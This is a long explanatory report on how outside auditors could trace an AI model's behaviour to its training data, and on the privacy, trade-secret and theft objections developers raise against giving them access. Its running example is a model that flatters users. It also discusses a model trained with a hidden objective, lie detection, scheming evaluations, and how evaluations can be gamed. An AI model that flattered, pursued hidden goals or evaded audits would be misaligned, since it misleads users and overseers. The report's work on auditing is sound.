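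The GPT-2 result offers little reassurance, because TRAK scored only 0.169 even with the right architecture, so the score had little room to fall when DistilGPT2 was used instead. By the noise estimates of Vary and colleagues, a perfect method would score about 0.85 on GPT-2 with one retraining per subset. DistilGPT2 is also a compressed copy of GPT-2, so it was always likely to behave like the original, and an auditor of a proprietary model would not have such a copy. The third proxy is perhaps a fairer guide because it learned to write from a separate collection of simple stories before the fine-tuning. But it is also far smaller, and we can't tell from the experiment which difference lowered its score.

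An auditor who can also query the target can use distillation, training the proxy to imitate the target's outputs as well as to fit the data. This barely changed the LDS of the matching proxy, which went from 0.324 to 0.332 for ResNet-9 and from 0.169 to 0.167 for GPT-2. The distilled proxies did imitate the targets more closely, but TRAK works from gradients, which can be very different in two models with similar outputs.

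In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues computed scores on GPT-2 before fine-tuning. These scores had an LDS of 0.182, slightly above the 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. The researchers also fine-tuned on only the top-scoring 60% of the training passages, and selecting by either set of scores gave better data than selecting at random. This is useful for choosing training data with less compute, but it is a concern for an auditor, because scores that do equally well without the training run can't contain much information about what happened in that run. Zhang and colleagues also note that LDS cannot show whether a proxy reproduces the attribution scores of one specific trained model.

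All of these models are small. The largest target had 124 million weights, and each proxy trained on about 5,000 examples. Some evidence suggests that attribution carries over between sizes. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which scores from models with 125 million weights were used to select useful data for a model with 1.3 billion. That model was about ten times larger, but the gap between a proxy that an auditor could afford and a commercial model may be far wider. A proxy with 1.5% as many weights as a 100-billion-weight model would still have 1.5 billion, and it would have to train on the same corpus.

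The experiments also assume that the auditor has the entire corpus. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption partly by pointing to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. However, these summaries don't give an auditor the data needed to train a proxy.

For the flattering model, the corpus would let the auditor confirm that the 2,000 examples exist and match the developer's description, provided the developer handed over the real corpus. Instead of computing attribution scores, the auditor could then train the proxy twice, with and without those examples. If the proxy flatters much less without them, examples of that kind can cause the habit. They may still not have caused it in the developer's model, which could have flattered users before preference training began, as the models Yang and colleagues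 studied did. If removing the examples makes no difference, the developer can reply that the proxy was too small or built differently, and the auditor would have no good answer.

### The model without the corpus

An auditor who has the model's weights but not its training corpus has no examples to score. If the developer hands over only 2,000 examples that it blames for a model's behavior, a gradient method would score them whether or not the model was trained on them. The auditor would first have to find out whether it was, which is membership inference rather than attribution.

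Most membership tests rely on the model's loss. A model tends to predict its training text better than other text, so a surprisingly low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. But the loss may also be low because the text is ordinary or because other pages quote it. For a result to be convincing, the tester has to show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it rarely flags text the model didn't train on.

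Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can show that a membership test has a low false positive rate on a commercial model. That rate is how often a model trained without the text would test positive anyway. Measuring it directly means training many such models on the rest of the corpus, which the tester doesn't have and couldn't afford to train on. The tester has only one finished model and can't tell whether it is typical. For example, half of all models trained without a passage might still have a low loss on it by chance. A tester who tried the same loss threshold on other unused passages might see no false positives, although the true rate for this passage is 50%.

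Researchers have tried to get round this by testing the model on text it can't have seen, usually text published after the developer stopped collecting data. However, newer articles mention newer events and differ in topic and style, so the model may predict the older ones better even if it wasn't trained on them. Comparing texts published closer together reduces this problem. One group compared scientific papers from the month before OpenLLaMA's cutoff with papers from the month after. But this only works for documents near the cutoff, and the developer may have copied that source a year earlier, in which case none of the papers tested were in the corpus.

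A third approach compares a published text with drafts that the author kept private. This is flawed because publishing a text also changes what the rest of the internet contains. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model trained without any page of the books would still assign the Harry Potter version a higher probability, because its training data included Wikipedia and fan sites.

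The tests they do accept mostly depend on someone making a random choice before the developer collects the data. A publisher could draw a random string from a set of equally likely ones and hide it in an article, where no human reader would notice it. After training, the tester ranks every string in the set by the model's loss and calls the result positive if the real one is among the best k. If the model never trained on the string, its place in the ranking is pure chance, so:

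false-positive rate ≤ k / (number of possible strings)

With 1,000 possible strings and k = 10, the false-positive rate is at most 1%, and the tester doesn't need to know anything about the corpus. These planted strings are called canaries. Watermarking is similar. The publisher uses a secret random key to slightly favour certain words, and a model trained on the text picks up the preference, which is detectable with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked. The remaining option requires no planting. The auditor gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, which would almost never happen by chance.

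An auditor who arrives after training cannot plant anything in the preference data, though the developer or the firm that supplied the raters could have done so earlier. Preference data also often consists of answers written by the developer's own models, and a model usually predicts text in its own style well even if it never trained on it. In a copyright dispute, the developer would want the test to be negative, but our hypothetical developer wants it to be positive. If it needed data to blame, it could hand over 2,000 flattering answers to which its model already assigned high probability.

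Two papers from 2026 improve on the older tests. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, split each document into chunks, combine several loss-based signals for each chunk, and give the whole document a score that a few very suspicious chunks can raise. They compare that score with the scores of n documents known to be absent from the corpus:

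p = (1 + number of absent documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 99 absent documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, then flags suspicious documents while keeping the expected share of false accusations within a chosen limit. It needs many absent documents if only a few of the documents being checked were used in training. With a limit of 10%, an auditor checking 2,000 documents would need at least 19,999 absent ones to flag a single document, but only 199 to flag a hundred together.

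The guarantee holds only if the documents under test that the developer didn't use are interchangeable with those known to be absent from training, so that swapping them would not change the pattern of scores. Niu and colleagues prove that if the real pattern is off by an amount δ, the error rate rises by at most δ, but an auditor who can't tell which documents were used can't measure δ. One of their four case studies has this problem because it treats 105 books published by 2021 as possibly used and 60 published in 2023 as unused. In the other three, someone had deliberately withheld documents of the same type from training, so the assumption is reasonable.

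The two papers are more alike than they seem, because withholding documents at random before training satisfies both sets of conditions. For a proprietary model, usually only the developer can do this. Niu and colleagues also need the probability the model gave to every token, a small set of documents whose status is known (which they suggest the developer might supply), and, for fine-tuning data, query access to the model as it was before fine-tuning.

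The other paper, *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), uses the weights. It builds on the observation that a finished model's gradients tend to align on examples it trained on and scatter on others. Its method, GradAudit, computes the gradient for an image-text pair, divides it into slices, and ignores the slices that don't distinguish known training examples from examples known to be outside the training data. It then measures how closely the remaining slices match the average for known training examples. The method therefore needs a reference set of both kinds of example as well as the weights.

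GradAudit's results are given as AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a random training example above a random unused one, where 50% is guessing. It scored between 63.7% and 92.7% across seven experiments. Its best result was on a fine-tuned model where the loss alone scored 90.9%, so access to the weights added very little. Access added much more on an image-retrieval model, where GradAudit scored 87.2% and the best alternative 59.3%. On the largest model, with 8.2 billion weights, GradAudit scored only 63.7% on pretraining data.

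At a 5% false-positive rate, GradAudit caught 21.5% of the used examples for that largest model. At those rates, the test would flag about 430 of the 2,000 preference examples if the developer had used them all and about 100 if it had used none. The auditor couldn't say much about any single example but could tell the two cases apart. The test would be much less helpful for checking that the examples are gone from the next model, because it misses most of the examples a developer used.

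Those figures come from experiments where the researchers knew which examples were in the training data or had a close substitute. Zhu and colleagues also estimated how many of 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films three models had trained on. They had no examples confirmed to be outside the training data, so they made some by pairing pictures with the wrong captions. For one model, the estimate was 91% with GradAudit, but 31% and 24% with two older tests. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that older tests badly underestimate the use of copyrighted material. They may be right, but nobody outside the developer knows the true figure, and the gap would look the same if GradAudit overestimates.

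An auditor of preference data needs to know which of two answers the rater chose. A test might show that both answers were in the corpus but miss that the developer had swapped the labels. In one experiment, GradAudit distinguished correct image–caption pairs from shuffled ones, in which the model had seen both halves but never together, with an AUROC of 85.5%. A similar test for preference labels might work, at least for an auditor with the weights.

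Even a perfect membership test would not show how the 2,000 examples affected the model, and it could not reveal a worse source of flattery in data the auditor never saw.

### Candidate documents and the model's answers

Sometimes an outsider has only the model's answers and some documents that might have influenced them, as when a newspaper compares its own archive with a chatbot's replies.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a benchmark for tracing a model's answers to its training documents. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that don't exist, then further trained nine open-weight models, with roughly one to eight billion weights, on the articles and rewritten versions of them. They asked each model short questions about the articles, and each tracing method had to list the ten documents most likely to have supplied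 the answer. To catch methods that only match topics, they also wrote decoys that kept an article's subject, name and style but removed or changed the facts needed to answer.

Li and colleagues tested eleven search methods, and the best put a correct document in its top ten results 37.3% of the time on average. This overstates what an auditor would get, because the researchers picked the best method separately for each model and type of question, after seeing the results. An auditor would have to choose in advance, and the choice matters a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, one method found the right document 33.3% of the time when given both the question and the answer, and 4.3% of the time when given only the answer.

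Li and colleagues also tested two methods of their own, which averaged 42.3% and 52.2%. Both rely on the model's hidden states, so an auditor who sees only the model's answers can't use them. The better one also had to be trained on answers whose sources were already known. All the methods did badly on questions that referred to a fact indirectly. The best search methods fell to 12.0% and the best method overall to 17.7%.

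According to the paper, a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". The benchmark was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the nine models had trained on the articles and the right article was always among the candidates. These methods return ten documents for any input, so if the newspaper's archive was never in the corpus, the newspaper would still get a list of ten articles, and they might look convincing.

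This kind of search is close to useless for the flattering model. It looks for a document containing a particular fact, and flattery isn't a fact that one document supplies. A search for text resembling a flattering answer would return many agreeable passages from anywhere in the candidate set.

### The model's answers alone

An auditor with no documents can still run flattery benchmarks with ordinary access to an API, the interface through which software sends a model prompts and gets replies. If the old model is still available, the auditor can compare it with the new one and confirm that flattery fell, and by how much, without the developer's cooperation. The auditor cannot tell why it fell, because a hidden instruction like the one OpenAI used against goblins could have the same visible effect as repaired training data.

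A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that auditors with only outside access can also miss the behaviour itself. In their auditing game, teams investigated a model that had been given a hidden objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, and the team limited to API access did not.

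The successful team had both the corpus and the weights, so the comparison between the two teams doesn't show which kind of access made the difference. Access to the corpus can help because an auditor who reads the training data may come across text that gives the objective away, while an auditor with only an API has to guess which prompts to try. Winning the game also didn't require attribution. The teams had to discover what the model was trying to do, whereas our auditor already knows that the model flatters and wants to know which data made it do so. The game does support giving auditors the corpus early, while they are still deciding what to look for.

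### Can more queries or compute make up for missing access?

Developers resist opening up their models, so it would help to know whether other resources could make up for limited access. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this by varying three resources at once: how many of the model's internal layers the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make (which they call "data", though they don't mean training data), and how large a neural network the auditor could train to do the audit. They then looked for combinations that gave the same accuracy, which show how much of one resource can replace a given amount of another.

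The answer differed across their three tasks. In the first, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but small auditing networks, and a larger network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, so anyone who collects enough of them can measure it.

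In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot the substitutions. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the network. It rose by 0.08 on average when the auditor could see the raw score behind each prediction, and by a further 0.06 with access to the last hidden layer. Access to the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, perhaps because that layer keeps details of the input that later layers discard.

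The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. More queries could partly replace access. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer. Combining 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing. Results also depended on the model. Auditors who saw only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on one model and 0.91 on another, so a rule about access that suited the second would not suit the first. When Goyal and colleagues tried the detectors on new kinds of lies, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and in some cases more access or more transcripts made detection worse.

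None of the three tasks was attribution, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights and training data for later work. Their results still help to sort the auditor's questions about the flattering model. Measuring how much the model flatters is like measuring the fairness gap, so an auditor who wants to know whether flattery has fallen should ask for many queries and not bargain hard for the weights. Finding what caused the flattery is more like the second task at its lowest level of access. Two models trained on different data can give much the same answers, and if they do, no number of queries will reveal which data each one had.

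An auditor with enough compute can partly make up for not having the weights by retraining from scratch or training a proxy, though a bad guess about the architecture lowered the LDS from 0.32 to 0.10. The corpus has no comparable substitute, because membership tests and document searches answer different questions. An auditor who can't get both should therefore choose the corpus over the weights, and accept that the findings will apply to models similar to the developer's and perhaps not to the one the developer sells.

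## What do developers say access would expose, and how strong are the objections?

An auditor needs the training corpus more than any other input, and developers have many reasons to withhold it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes training datasets as one of the more contentious points between developers and evaluators because they are commercially, legally and ethically sensitive. A developer can object that access would reveal other people's data and its own trade secrets, and would increase the risk of model theft and lawsuits. The strength of each objection depends on whether the material would be released to the public, copied to an auditor's computers, or only shown on a screen in the developer's office.

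### Personal data

A corpus scraped from the web contains names, addresses and people's accounts of their illnesses. Some developers can also train on what people write in their other products, as Meta can with Facebook and Instagram posts. Contracts usually limit who may see licensed records. Giving an auditor access would let another outsider read all this data. The people described in it are not party to the agreement between the developer and the auditor, so neither can waive the privacy objection for them.

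In Europe the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers information about any identifiable person, even information that the person posted publicly. Reading a record counts as "processing" it, so an auditor who opens one preference example with a user's name in it comes under the rules. Before an outside party may do that, several conditions have to hold:

- Whoever decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, needs a legal basis. Nobody can collect consent from everyone in a web corpus, so an auditor would rely either on a law that requires the audit or on "legitimate interests", which means weighing the audit against the interests of the people in the data.
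- The audit has to be compatible with the purpose for which the developer collected the data, unless a law provides for it.
- The auditor may use only the data that the audit needs. This is the principle of minimisation.
- Data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation needs a further exception, for instance that the person plainly made it public.
- The controller has to tell people about the processing, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

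A developer can avoid some of this by hiring the auditor as a "processor", a contractor who handles personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. Their contract has to cover confidentiality, security and the deletion or return of the data afterwards, and the processor doesn't need a separate legal basis. This works for a firm that stores or labels data but works badly for an auditor. An auditor who looks only where the developer says to look isn't independent, and a processor who starts deciding what to examine legally becomes a controller. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, treats a financial auditor who chooses which records to examine as a controller for the same reason.

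An independent attribution audit therefore probably needs its own legal basis, most securely a law that authorises it. Access would still have limits. Cen and Alur point out that even EU regulators must keep their handling of personal data necessary and proportionate.

The GDPR still applies when auditors view data on site, because viewing counts as processing. But on-site viewing creates no second copy that someone could lose or steal, and the developer can log every record the auditor opens.

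Minimisation helps attribution more than it helps most audits, because the software has to process every example but a person has to read very few. In the case of the flattering model, the auditor would read the 2,000 blamed preference pairs and perhaps a few hundred of the highest-scoring examples from elsewhere in the corpus. The developer could hide names and addresses in the displayed text without affecting the scores, as long as the software computed the scores from the original text. The privacy objection is strong against sending the corpus to an auditor's computers, but fairly weak against running the calculation where the data already sits and showing the auditor a small, masked selection.

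### Records that leak through the results

Attribution results can expose training records even if the corpus never leaves the developer's premises. Influence functions are a form of "example-based explanation", which explains a model's output by pointing to training examples. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of research on the subject, classes such explanations as a direct breach of the training data's privacy. Someone who is shown a record as an influential training example knows it was in the corpus without needing membership inference.

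Someone could also deliberately use attribution to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. A training example tends to influence the model's prediction about itself, so an attacker who already has someone's record can submit it and see whether it comes back. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) tested this by requesting the 1, 5 or 10 training examples that most influenced the model's prediction about each training record and checking whether the record itself was among them. The share of records exposed fell as the dataset grew. The tests used simple classifiers, in one case with only 1,800 training records, so the rates are weak evidence about language models.

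The three-number model from the section on methods shows who is most at risk. Its corpus was 1, 2 and 6, and its single weight settled at 3. The formula for an example's influence on its own loss is (1/n) · gᵀH⁻¹g, which here is a third of the squared gradient:

| Training example | Gradient | Influence on its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 | −3 | 3 |

The 6 has by far the most influence on itself because it is unlike the others. In a real corpus, the equivalent might be the only patient with a rare disease, who could be harmed more by exposure than most people.

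The usual remedy for this sort of leak is differential privacy, which adds random noise to make it hard to tell whether any one record was included. This is awkward for attribution because it limits how much any one example can affect the model. Training is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. For example, if ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. If a model trained without Anna's message would flatter a particular user with probability 50%, a model trained with it would do so with probability at most 55.3%.

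An attribution score estimates the effect of including Anna's message, and the privacy guarantee limits that same effect. It protects her by ensuring that her message made little difference, so no other way of adding noise could give her this protection and still leave a large influence for the auditor to find. For a group of k examples, the limit loosens to e^(kε). With 2,000 examples and ε = 0.1, that is e²⁰⁰, which is effectively no limit, so the group can have a large effect and an auditor can detect it.

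Developers rarely use private training for large language models, because the noise it adds makes the models worse. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) considers private training as a defence against leaks from a different kind of explanation, which highlights parts of the input, and notes that little work had been done on reducing such leaks.

A developer could instead train normally and add noise to the results it releases. Suppose each of the 2,000 preference examples raises the model's flattery rate by 0.0001, for a total of 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The developer caps any one person's contribution to a released total at 0.001 and, to get the same ε of 0.1, adds noise with a typical size of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. That noise is 100 times as large as a single example's score, which disappears. But the group's total is 20 times as large as the noise, so the auditor can still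 confirm the developer's claim. (This ignores the small effect that removing one person has on everyone else's scores.)

Privacy gets harder to protect as the auditor asks more questions. An auditor who gets the total for a group, and then the total for the same group without one person, can subtract to find that person's contribution. To prevent this, the noise added to the answers has to grow with the number of questions, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how many the auditor can ask.

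Privacy protection therefore degrades group scores much less than individual ones, and tests by Lee and colleagues had already suggested that group scores were more trustworthy. The protection is a bigger problem for people who need a score for one document, such as an author claiming a royalty or an investigator tracing a single malicious web page.

### Trade secrets

The fullest public statement of this objection comes from a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claimed that the sources of its data, the sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets. It argued that developers' models differ largely because some developers have data that others lack. In its example, most developers would think to get legal text from the courts' own websites, but one that also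 used the legal site Justia might get a better model, and its rivals would start using Justia too as soon as they found out.

If xAI is right, the data mixture (the share of training from each source) is probably the most revealing thing an auditor could request. Filters are nearly as revealing, because they show which data the developer has found helpful. Architecture is also valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods were a year out of date would need nearly three times as much computing power to match an up-to-date rival. A learning-rate schedule is less useful alone, but it would help someone who has the rest of the recipe.

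These secrets need different protection from the corpus, because an auditor who sees a mixture or a schedule in a secure room can remember it afterwards, while nobody can memorise a corpus. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises the related worry that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. It suggests borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, separation of duties, and limiting each person's access to what the job requires. For attribution, the developer could also label its sources with codes and reveal a source's name only if that source turned out to matter. This would hide most of the source names, but not the proportions of the mixture.

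Under both Californian and US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Publication ends that protection, which is why xAI objected so strongly to it, but confidential disclosure need not. xAI's engineers know the company's secrets, which remain protected because the engineers have signed confidentiality agreements, and an auditor could sign one too. xAI also told the court that it gives staff access to datasets only for limited periods and according to their role, which is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend for outsiders.

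The leading American case on compelled disclosure is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide test data that the chemical company Monsanto had given the federal environmental regulator. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for taking them. But it held that Monsanto had a claim only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. When Monsanto submitted later data, it knew the terms and accepted them in return for the right to sell its products. A government that wanted auditors to see training data would therefore do best to set the terms before developers hand anything over, and then keep any promise of secrecy. EU law is more permissive, since the 2016 Trade Secrets Directive treats legally required disclosure as lawful.

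#### California's AB 2013

xAI was trying to stop a Californian law called AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available in California to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary has to cover at least 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. The law reaches back to models released since 2022. It has exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems but none for trade secrets.

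Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that such a summary would reveal much. He argues that if xAI has invented a clever rule for filtering data, it can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. Hattingh also thinks xAI could not reasonably have expected the law to leave its training data unregulated, because it invested when AI regulation was only beginning.

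On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's argument too abstract because the company had not alleged that it used unique datasets or distinctive cleaning methods. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on its claim that the law compels speech, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. The ruling leaves open whether the law is constitutional.

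xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of the company's case at a hearing on 18 November 2026, and that they cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

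The case gives auditors only limited encouragement. xAI lost the first round partly because California requires so little disclosure. An attribution audit needs far more: the data itself, the filtering code and, for most methods, the training settings. Hattingh notes that trade-secret claims are easier to establish for "nuts and bolts" information of this kind. A developer resisting an audit could also describe its secrets in detail, which xAI failed to do.

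xAI's best argument was that publishing technical details about datasets helps only competitors, because consumers can't use the details. That doesn't apply to an auditor, who can use them and has no rival model to improve. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators instead of the public might serve some of the same purposes.

#### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires training-content summaries similar to California's. Developers must make them "sufficiently detailed" and follow a European Commission template. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so that copyright holders can enforce their rights while developers keep their trade secrets. Under the template, most developers have to list only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, and give the overall size of the data in broad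 bands. For commercially licensed data, a developer has to say little more than that it has licences.

These summaries leave out most of what xAI wants to protect, but the Act separately allows confidential access. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and the Act requires people who help enforce it to keep what they learn confidential.

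### Theft of the model

Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and the result is a file that anyone with enough hardware can copy and run. A thief could also retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards, which is why governments as well as companies worry about the theft of weights. Attribution adds to the problem because the more accurate methods need checkpoints and gradients as well as the final weights. The sizes below are for a model with 100 billion weights, at four bytes per number:

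| Item | Size | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 0.4 terabytes | A working copy of the product |
| Complete checkpoint from late in training | 1.2 terabytes | Nearly the same model, perhaps without its safety training, and the means to continue training it |
| Complete checkpoint from early in training | 1.2 terabytes | A poor model, but some insight into the recipe |
| Gradient for one example | 0.4 terabytes | Clues about the weights or about the example |
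| Gradient shrunk to 4,096 numbers, as in TRAK | 16 kilobytes | Much weaker clues |
| One attribution score | 4 bytes | Next to nothing about the weights |

Leaking a checkpoint from late in training would do about as much harm as leaking the final weights. SOURCE needs a checkpoint from each segment of training, so giving an auditor copies would create more files worth stealing.

Gradients carry a less obvious risk, because one gradient can expose either the model or the data, depending on what the person looking at it already has. In the three-number model, the gradient is the weight minus the example, so an auditor who submits the example 6 and gets back −3 can work out that the weight is 3, and someone who has the weight and sees the same gradient can work out that the example was 6. The equations are far harder to solve in a large model, but Charnock and colleagues cite research in which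 outsiders used this kind of internal access to recover parts of a model, and they warn that outsiders might in some cases recover the weights.

Shrinking the gradients helps, but less than the table suggests. To recover 100 billion independent weights from 4,096 numbers at a time, an attacker would need at least 24 million shrunk gradients, and an auditor scoring a billion training examples would need a billion of them. The small size of each gradient therefore doesn't rule out the attack, though the attack may not work for other reasons.

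The auditor doesn't need the gradients once the software has turned them into scores. The calculation can run entirely on the developer's servers, where the weights, checkpoints and gradients already are, and the auditor can receive only the scores and a few top-ranked examples. Charnock and colleagues recommend the same approach for other kinds of evaluation, with evaluators working either on site or through an interface that keeps the model's parameters on the developer's servers. They also suggest accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything an evaluator does.

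With those precautions, the risk of theft still justifies not sending files to an auditor, but it is a weak reason to refuse the audit. Charnock and colleagues warn that the developer's staff would have to build and supervise the arrangements, and that the developer could alter the results because it would control the machines the auditor relies on. Secure enclaves are one proposed safeguard against such tampering.

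### Evidence for lawsuits

Bucknall and colleagues write that a developer may also keep its training data secret for less respectable reasons, to protect itself from copyright claims or to conceal that it has mishandled data. Publishers have accused developers of training on pirated books and paywalled articles. In the United States, developers usually argue that training is "fair use" of copyrighted work, but this is far from settled. An auditor who searched the corpus for the cause of a model's flattery might find pirated novels, and a court could order the auditor to hand over notes about them.

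The argument for this objection is better than the motive behind it. If everything in a company's files can end up in court, its lawyers will advise it to keep fewer files, and attribution depends on checkpoints and logs that developers have little obligation to save. A company that opened its corpus voluntarily would also take on a legal risk that its more secretive rivals avoided. Attribution scores could also mislead a court, because a ranked list with numbers looks like proof even though the best-known methods can do no better than chance on some tests.

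The last of these worries is smaller than it seems, at least for copyright. If a developer copied a book without permission, it did so when it collected the data, whether or not the book had any measurable effect on the model. The evidence that puts the developer at risk is the list of what the corpus contains. Attribution scores would matter more in a dispute over how much to pay, where they might help the developer by suggesting that a particular author's work had barely any influence.

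Legal risk is not a good reason to refuse an audit, just as a company can't reasonably refuse a financial audit because the accountants might find fraud. The risk comes from how the developer collected its data, and the audit only makes that easier to discover. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that writers and artists are fundamentally protesting against non-disclosure, because they can't exercise their rights over work if they don't know that a developer used it. For them, a developer's fear of being sued is a reason for more openness.

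An auditor may find things it was not looking for, which is a good reason to settle in advance what it will do with them. Complete confidentiality would make developers more willing to cooperate, but it could also make the auditor complicit in hiding wrongdoing. The United States has a compromise for air-accident investigations. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages, but the people suing can still gather the underlying facts by other means. A similar rule for attribution would keep unreliable scores out of court without making it harder for claimants to get access to the training corpus.

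The legal risk of an audit also depends on what the developer has claimed. An auditor could confirm that the 2,000 preference examples exist, and test whether they cause flattery, without access to any books in the corpus. Checking that nothing else in the corpus contributed as much requires scoring all of it, including any data that could create legal trouble for the developer. The developer could avoid this full scoring by making a narrower claim.

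### The auditor's secrets

Auditors also have information they want to keep private, and Bucknall and colleagues think most proposals for secure access overlook this. They call the difficulty a "mutual privacy problem" and define it with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. If P_M and R_E overlap, there is a privacy problem, because the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private. If P_E and R_M overlap too, the problem is mutual.

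For the flattering model, the first overlap contains the corpus, the weights and the training settings. The second contains the auditor's prompts for bringing out flattery and its instructions for grading the answers. The developer may not care about the prompts themselves, but it wants to know that the auditor is keeping to the agreed scope and handling data safely, and the simplest way to check is to watch everything the auditor does.

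Watching matters because a developer that knows the test can prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout. A developer that had seen the flattery prompts could train its next model to answer those prompts bluntly without changing its general habit of flattery.

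The danger of the developer learning the prompts is greatest for claims about a new model, such as the claim that removing the examples worked. For claims about an existing model, training is over, so learning the prompts can't change what happened, but it could influence which records the developer chooses to provide. Most of that danger goes away if the developer has to commit to a specific corpus and set of checkpoints before seeing any prompts. The parties can arrange this without new technology, though the auditor would still need a way to tell that the records are the real ones.

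Bucknall and colleagues consider two arguments against letting evaluators keep their work secret. The first is that the public should be able to scrutinise evaluations too. They suggest accrediting evaluators as a partial substitute for that scrutiny. The second is that developers can help if they know what the evaluator is trying to do. Anthropic, for example, said it could have made an outside audit of its model more successful if it had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators more access and information would bring many of the same benefits.

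That reply is less convincing for attribution than for testing a model's behaviour. An auditor working through a training run will constantly need to ask what a file contains or why a batch is missing, and only the developer's engineers can answer. Auditors could sensibly discuss the records openly with them and keep the prompts and grading instructions secret. The developer would still see this secret material if it ran the calculation itself, unless a neutral intermediary or a secure enclave stood between the two. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist an intermediary because it would reduce their control. Evaluators can't insist on one, because they depend on voluntary agreements and a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away.

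## What access have outsiders been given so far?

Outsiders saw more of the leading AI developers' internal work in 2026 than in earlier years, but none of the arrangements announced by early December gave them everything needed for attribution. Evaluators have read transcripts and internal documents, interviewed staff and sent prompts to unreleased models. OpenAI has also promised some of them checkpoints, source code and training data. The announced terms don't mention optimizer states, gradients or attribution runs. Lawyers suing OpenAI have had wider access to its training text than any safety evaluator has reported, but only to search it.

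### Testing a nearly finished model

Until recently, outside evaluation usually meant sending prompts to a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research tests whether models "scheme", meaning covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 of the organisation's assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, many on finished or nearly finished models.

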